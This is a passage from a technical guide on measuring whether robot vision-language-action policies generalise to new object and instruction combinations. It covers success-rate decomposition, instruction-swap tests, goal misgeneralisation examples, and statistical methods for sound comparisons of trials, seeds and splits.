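The last two rows of the specimen table have the same success rate for different reasons. With unseen combinations, the robot went to the named object only half the time but nearly always picked it up once there. At 60 centimetres, it usually went to the right object but failed half its grasps. More practice at long reaches would probably help with the second problem but not the first.

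The formula that Zhang and colleagues use keeps the two problems apart:

P(success) = P(right referent) × P(finish | right referent),

where the referent is the object or place that the instruction picks out and the second factor covers only the episodes in which the robot reached it. This gives 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48 for unseen combinations and 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 for the longer distance. The researchers call the factors binding and competence. A task with several steps has its own pair of factors for each step, since a robot may pick up the right bottle and then carry it to the wrong shelf.

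A simpler measure is how often the robot grasps any object. If it rarely does, it probably lacks the skill. If it often grasps something but seldom the named object, it is choosing the wrong target. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, SmolVLA never succeeded in the test with held-out pairings, but this measure showed that it could still grasp objects.

The second factor is unreliable when the robot rarely reaches the right object. SmolVLA ended near the named object in only 2 of the 100 episodes in that test, too few to show whether it could grasp the object. The few episodes in which a robot reaches the right object may also be unusually easy. Moving the arm there first, as Zhang and colleagues did in one experiment, tests the skill directly.

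The designer also has to define what counts as choosing an object. Li and colleagues compared the first object the robot touches with the first one it moves by at least 5 centimetres. In one set of trials, the robot touched the wrong object first in 21 successful episodes, but in 15 of them that object moved less than 5 centimetres, so the robot had probably just brushed against it. The stricter measure also has a drawback, because some tasks do not require moving any candidate object.

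Li and colleagues recorded what moved in each of the 9,587 failures in a larger set of 13,200 episodes, all in scenes where the robot had to pick one of several objects. The robot displaced a wrong object in 84.6 per cent of the failures, only the right object in 3.0 per cent, and nothing in 12.4 per cent. Two scenes with success rates below 10 per cent failed in different ways. The robot displaced only a wrong object in 72 per cent of failures when the target was a block on a plate, but displaced nothing in 60 per cent when the target was a block behind a can.

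Wilcox and colleagues use a language-following rate,

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the requested task and D the share in which it completes a different task that the scene allows. They publish S and L, from which D and the share of episodes with no completed task follow approximately. The table gives these figures for π0.5 with two arms, in per cent.

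| Test | Requested task | Another task | No task | Language-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 69 | 5 | 26 | 93 |
| Unseen compositions | 38 | 9 | 53 | 80 |
| Unseen object types | 19 | 46 | 35 | 29 |

For unseen object types, the robot's main problem was evidently choosing the right target. The 80 per cent rate for unseen compositions is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out the 53 per cent of episodes in which the robot completed nothing. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that such episodes may involve a misunderstood instruction, poor execution or both.

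### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities under new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. They distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games. The agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, much as several rules fitted the diagonal training set of cubes and plates.

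The researchers counted capability failures, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, where it reached the end but missed the coin. They also calculated how often an agent that cannot see the coin would run into it by chance. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than such an agent would, so the coin apparently still had some influence on them. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation.

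*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the test setting. For a robot, this means showing that it could have picked up the named object. The failures on unseen combinations in the specimen table fit the description, because the robot can grasp these objects but goes to the wrong one half the time. The failures at 60 centimetres are mostly capability failures.

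Robot models show the same pattern. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, took scenes from LIBERO's Object suite and changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object. π0.5 completed the task with the newly named object in 11.5 per cent of trials and with the original object in 69.5 per cent. On a real robot, the figures were 5.8 and 74.2 per cent.

Such results show what the robot did but not why. Li and colleagues note that a robot may take the wrong object because it ignored the instruction or misperceived the objects. In the simulated experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a simple classifier could accurately identify the newly named target from the models' internal activations, so the models had encoded the new instruction even though they rarely acted on it.

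Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent can do far more damage pursuing the wrong goal. A success rate does not distinguish between the two, since both are scored as zero.

### Removing or swapping the instruction

A robot may succeed because the scene alone shows which task to do. One way to check is to run the same episodes without an instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that, without instructions, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on LIBERO's Object suite and from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on the Goal suite. The larger drop on Goal makes sense because its ten tasks share one scene. A robot that always did the same Goal task would still succeed 10 per cent of the time.

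Guo and colleagues tested π0.5 in scenes that test words such as "behind". Under training conditions, removing the instruction lowered the model's completion rate from 98.8 to 6.3 per cent, so it clearly needed the instruction. With the instruction intact but the objects in swapped positions, it completed only 42.5 per cent of tasks. The drop without the instruction therefore does not show that the model understood it.

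A blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which may disrupt the robot for reasons unrelated to meaning. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that an empty instruction strongly affected π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, while one that named an object not in the scene affected them comparatively little. These models may depend on receiving a normal-looking sentence but make little use of its nouns.

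Training a second model without any instructions avoids this problem, because blank input is normal for that model. *LangForce* (2026) reports this comparison on 24 simulated household tasks. The model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of episodes and the model trained with them in 47.8 per cent, so the instructions added only 3.2 percentage points.

Swapping the instruction for another valid one is usually more informative. The table shows π0.5's results, in per cent, on LIBERO's Object suite in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

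| Instruction | Completed the original task | Completed the newly requested task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | – |
| Object names replaced with random nouns | 96.6 | – |
| Unrelated sentence | 64.9 | – |
| Another object in the scene named as the target | 69.5 | 11.5 |

The last row shows that π0.5 usually does not follow its instructions closely, at least in these scenes, even though its score drops 33 points with an unrelated sentence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with OpenVLA-OFT over 21,350 episodes. The model followed a swapped instruction in the Goal suite but not where the layout predicted the task. A swap test should therefore use the same scenes as the main score.

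A stricter version starts from exactly the same scene each time and names each candidate object in turn. Li and colleagues count a scene as passed only if the robot follows all of the instructions, so a robot that always chooses the same object can never pass. A robot that chooses at random each time would pass 25 per cent of scenes with two candidates and about 4 per cent of those with three. Across their mix of scenes, this random baseline is 16 per cent.

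Ten robot models trained on ordinary demonstrations passed only 3.9 per cent of 1,000 starting scenes. In 68 per cent, they moved the same object whatever the instruction. This explains why their ordinary per-episode success rate was 77.0 per cent when the task was to pick the smaller block, which they tended to prefer anyway, but 1.2 per cent when it was to pick the block on the plate. The 3.9 per cent average obscures some real ability, since LingBot-VA followed every instruction in all ten starting scenes with three differently coloured objects.

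Scoring alternative instructions in pairs can also reveal a difference that single-trial scores do not show. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a model called Motus succeeded in 40.0 per cent of individual trials but followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs. π0.5 followed both in 29 of 40 pairs.

### How well could anyone do?

An expert's score on the same test cells shows how much of a drop is due to difficulty rather than novelty. In the specimen table, the human operator succeeds in only 60 per cent of episodes at 60 centimetres, and the robot succeeds 80 per cent as often. On unseen combinations, the operator succeeds in 97 per cent of episodes, and the robot succeeds only half as often. The robot's success rate is the same in both rows, but it has much more room to improve on unseen combinations.

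An expert's score is a less fair comparison when the expert has information that the tested agent lacks. The demonstrations in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* came from trained agents that received the exact position of every object. They succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of episodes, depending on the number of objects and how widely they were scattered. These scores show that the arm can do the task, but not that a robot could do it from camera images. A person who steers the arm using only those images is a fairer comparison.

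Li and colleagues used an agent based on GPT-6 to check whether their instructions were clear and their scenes solvable. It followed every instruction in 44 of 50 starting scenes (88 per cent). Because this agent controlled the robot through software tools, its success does not show that the other models had the necessary motor skills. To check those skills, the researchers ran the models on the ten training tasks used to build the test scenes. Nine of the ten models succeeded in at least 70 per cent of episodes on nine or more of these tasks, so a lack of skill cannot explain most of their failures on the test scenes.

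## How many trials, seeds and splits does a sound comparison need?

A success rate is an estimate, and repeating the experiment would give a somewhat different number. The size of the difference depends on what the researchers repeat or change. They could run new episodes with the same trained agent, retrain the agent from other random starting weights, hold out different cells, or choose other settings or another checkpoint (a version of the network saved during training). The "±" after a score rarely covers more than one or two of these four sources of variation.

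### What a "±" covers

Yang and colleagues report that π0.5 trained with CRAFT succeeded 84.2 ± 0.3 per cent of the time on the unseen cube-and-plate pairs. The 0.3 is the standard deviation over three evaluations of the same checkpoint with different random seeds, so it does not measure variation between training runs. A second training run might score 80 per cent or 60. The three evaluations also used the same 50 starting states for each pair, so the 0.3 leaves out some of the variation between episodes too.

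Hill and colleagues trained five agents from different random weights in each condition, so their ± includes variation between training runs as well as between episodes. This makes it much larger than a ± for episodes alone. In the putting task, agents in the grid world with a fixed view averaged 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 14 points, so a laboratory that trained only one agent could easily have reported 30 or 50 per cent.

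The ± symbol is also ambiguous, because it can mark either a standard deviation or a confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues report π0.5's score on their changed tasks as 39.0 ± 3.4 per cent, where 3.4 is half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

A comparison needs at least enough training runs to make a perfect separation between two methods unlikely by chance. Suppose two training methods are equally good and a researcher trains three agents with each. The six scores can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these every agent from one method beats every agent from the other. A perfect separation therefore happens by chance 10 per cent of the time. With four runs per method it happens 3 per cent of the time (2 in 70), and with five, 0.8 per cent (2 in 252). A difference can be significant in a t-test with only three runs per method, but only because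 the test assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed that comparing average scores over a handful of runs can lead to wrong conclusions about which algorithm is better. They recommend reporting confidence intervals, computed by resampling the runs within each task, and the probability that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other.

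### Intervals for a success rate

For the variation between episodes alone, the Wilson interval works well even with few trials. If an agent succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. On the real robot, π0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts at unseen pairs. Here p is 0.15 and z²/n is 0.064, so the formula becomes (0.182 ± 0.096) / 1.064, or 8 to 26 per cent.

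| Successes | Rate, per cent | 95% interval, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0–43 |
| 19 of 20 | 95 | 76–99 |
| 9 of 60 | 15 | 8–26 |
| 43 of 60 | 72 | 59–81 |
| 312 of 800 | 39 | 36–42 |

The intervals for ordinary fine-tuning (9 of 60) and CRAFT (43 of 60) are far apart, so chance variation between episodes cannot plausibly explain the difference between these two checkpoints. The results for each of the 12 unseen pairs are much less certain, because each pair had only five attempts. A robot that fails all five could still have a true success rate of 40 per cent.

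To plan a comparison, a researcher can estimate how many trials each policy needs with

n ≈ 7.85 · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)².

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between two policies' success rates at the usual 5 per cent level, a comparison needs about 95 trials per policy if the rates are 40 and 60 per cent, about 385 if they are 50 and 60, and about 1,560 if they are 50 and 55. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of real-robot trials at 10 to 60 per setting, which is enough to detect only large differences.

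### Why trials in one cell are not independent

Both formulas assume that trials are independent. That assumption failed when Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so the 25 attempts per policy are closer to five independent observations than to 25.

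Grouping trials into cells has the same effect. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, π0.5 averaged 39.0 per cent across 16 cells of 50 trials each, with the number of successes per cell ranging from 0 to 50. The interval of ± 3.4 points was calculated as if each of the 800 trials came from a different cell.

To find out how the average would vary with other cells of the same sort, a researcher can resample whole cells:

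1. Draw 16 cells at random from the 16, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 50 trials of every cell drawn and compute the average success rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

For π0.5, the confidence interval is roughly 23 to 56 per cent instead of 36 to 42, so the 800 trials carry about as much information as 33 trials from 33 different cells. The standard error is about 8.5 points, and unlimited trials in the same 16 cells would reduce it only to about 8.4. Spreading the same 800 trials over 160 similar cells, five in each, would reduce it to about 3.

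Resampling the differences cell by cell can also change the conclusion about a method. ReGuide raised π0.5's average by 55.5 points, with an interval of about 38 to 73, so the improvement is still clear. CAG raised it by 2.4 points, with an interval of about −5 to 12. CAG gained 27 successes in one cell, where the robot had to put the cream cheese in a drawer. Across the other 15 cells, it had 8 fewer successes than π0.5 alone, which left a net gain of 19.

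Resampling cells makes sense when the claim is about unseen combinations in general, because the cells are then a sample of those combinations. Even then, resampling treats the cells as a random sample, although researchers usually pick them by hand, and it ignores that two cells with the same object tend to succeed or fail together. If the claim is only about these 16 tasks, the variation between them is irrelevant and the interval of ± 3.4 points is, if anything, slightly too wide.

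With very few cells, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow, so it is better to report every score. When Yang and colleagues tested π0-FAST on five unseen pairs in LIBERO's Goal scene, it averaged 19.5 ± 0.7 per cent, but it scored 88 per cent on one pair and between 0 and 7 per cent on the other four.

### Other splits

Holding out different cells changes the training set, and therefore what the agent learns. Resampling the test cells keeps the training set fixed, so measuring this variation requires retraining the agent with different cells held out.

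There are 24 ways to assign each of four cubes to its own plate, and each gives a diagonal-type training set of four cells. Yang and colleagues used the assignment in which the colours match. That choice may matter, because "put each cube on the plate of its own colour" is an unusually simple shortcut, and most of the other 23 assignments have no similarly simple rule. A laboratory that can do five training runs could use a different assignment for each. The spread of the five scores would then reflect variation from both the training run and the split, although it couldn't separate the two.

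### Paired trials

Two policies are easier to compare when they start from the same states, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Matching the starting states can also reveal changes in the lab. After their lab was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding policy from four of the old starting arrangements. It failed all eight attempts, although it had succeeded in 13 of 20 from the same arrangements before. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they might have attributed the difference in results to the policies.

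Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute used a strict version of this design in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They grouped real-robot trials into bundles. In each bundle, every policy ran once, in random order, from the same starting arrangement, which the evaluator recreated using an image overlay. The evaluator did not know which policy was running. Each policy had 50 real trials or 200 simulated ones per task and condition. A separate group rechecked about 27 per cent of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3 per cent of those.

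For paired successes and failures, the exact McNemar test uses only the pairs in which the two policies had different results, and tests whether those pairs favour one policy. On the original LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 488 of 500 trials alone and 484 with ReGuide. It solved six starting states only with ReGuide and ten only without it. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 45 per cent of the time, so these trials give no evidence that ReGuide does harm on those tasks. Even if one policy wins every pair that differs, the test needs at least six such pairs to give a p-value below 5 per cent. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so a claim about new cells requires resampling as well.

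Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the difference, as the Toyota researchers also point out. For example, with five agents per condition, Hill and colleagues' results for the putting task give 95 per cent intervals of about 23 to 57 per cent in the grid world and 56 to 70 per cent in the 3D room. The intervals overlap slightly, but the 23-point difference in means is about 3.5 times its standard error, which is clearly significant.

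### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Checking results as they arrive and stopping once one policy is ahead makes false discoveries more likely under an ordinary significance test. Researchers are tempted to do this because real-robot trials are slow. Someone who tests at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points has about a 14 per cent chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good policies. Adding trials after an inconclusive result creates the same problem.

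Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. In STEP, a sequential test from Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, the researcher fixes the error level and the maximum number of trials in advance, then uses the test after each pair of trials to decide whether to stop or continue. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It handles only success and failure, but *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to partial credit with a test called N-SCORE.

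N-SCORE works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and after each pair of trials multiplies it by

1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policy, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also between 0 and 1. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore look after every pair and declare the new policy better as soon as the stake reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so eight wins without a loss are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). With one loss, it takes ten wins. The actual method adjusts ξ according to the earlier trials. On existing robot data, it needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed number.

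Comparing more policies raises the chance of a false alarm. Five policies make ten pairs, and if each of ten independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent among the ten tests, but each test then needs more trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials by running more of them on the policies that are hard to separate and by transferring the error allowance of each settled comparison to the remaining ones. The method limits the chance of any mistake in the whole ranking, leaves pairs unranked when the evidence is too weak, and needs up to 50 per cent fewer real trials than other rigorous methods.

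For a recombination test, the researcher has to mix the cells throughout the trials. If all the easy cells come first, an early stop leaves the hard ones untested. The researcher can run a full round of the held-out cells each time and use the round's average score as r₁ or r₀. All three methods compare particular trained policies, so showing that one training method is better than another still requires several training runs of each.

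### Choosing the checkpoint and settings

If researchers use the test cells to choose settings or decide when to stop training, luck will tend to inflate the reported score. For example, if six checkpoints each have a true success rate of 50 per cent and each gets 60 trials, the best of the six will score about 58 per cent on average.

Yang and colleagues chose among six checkpoints in this way for their cube-and-plate scores. Luck alone should add only a point or two to those scores, because each checkpoint had 1,800 episodes. The more serious problem is that they used results on the test cells to find the checkpoint that generalises. A user who wants the robot to handle new combinations has no such results to choose by, so the published scores describe the best case.

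Choosing by performance on the training cells avoids this leak, but that performance often doesn't help with the choice. The same researchers tried CAG, which exaggerates the instruction's influence, at several strengths. The table shows success rates in per cent for the LoRA version of π0.5 on the cube-and-plate task.

| CAG strength | Trained pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no exaggeration) | 100 | 46.3 |
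| 1.5 | 100 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 64.3 |
| 4 | 99.5 | 65.7 |
| 5 | 96.3 | 66.5 |

The first four settings tie on the trained pairs but differ by 18 points on the unseen ones. Yang and colleagues chose the strength based on scores on the unseen pairs, which gave 5 for this model. For π0, the same method gave a version that scored 6.8 per cent on unseen pairs and 50.5 per cent on trained ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning without CAG scored 2.8 per cent and 100 per cent respectively.

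Text models show the same pattern. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a Transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35 to 81 per cent by changing basic choices such as when to stop training. These differences were mostly invisible on ordinary test data, so the paper calls for separate validation sets that test generalisation. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. When they tuned image classifiers carefully and in the same way, ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods.

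The solution is to reserve some held-out cells for these choices, as Pearson and colleagues did with their image classifiers. In this version of the cube task, ● marks training cells, ◐ validation cells and ○ final test cells.

| | red plate | green plate | blue plate | yellow plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red cube** | ● | ◐ | ○ | ○ |
| **green cube** | ○ | ● | ◐ | ○ |
| **blue cube** | ○ | ○ | ● | ◐ |
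| **yellow cube** | ◐ | ○ | ○ | ● |

Every cube and every plate occurs once in validation and twice in the test. This leaves eight test cells instead of 12, which makes an interval based on cells about 22 per cent wider. Results on four validation cells may also predict test results poorly, as they did for Pearson and colleagues.

In a larger grid, the researcher can take the validation cells from the training set, but this leaves fewer combinations to train on. Another option is to hold out a different group of training cells in each of several runs, choose the settings that do best on average, and then train on all the training cells, though the extra runs multiply the training time. This is impossible when the training cells form a diagonal, because holding out any cell removes the only examples of its two values.

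Once a researcher acts on results from the final test cells, for example by adjusting a setting, those cells become validation cells and no longer provide a clean test.

### A reporting checklist

- The number of successes and trials in every cell, for each policy.
- What each "±" measures (standard deviation, standard error or interval) and what the researchers repeated to obtain it.
- The number of training runs per method and the number of different splits.
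- Whether an interval treats trials, cells or training runs as the independent units.
- Whether the policies shared starting states, in what order they ran, and whether the evaluator knew which was which.
- For paired trials, how many starting states each policy alone solved.
- The rule for stopping, fixed before the first trial, and the number of comparisons made.
- The data used to choose the checkpoint and every setting, for the baselines as well as the new method, and how many candidates the researchers tried.
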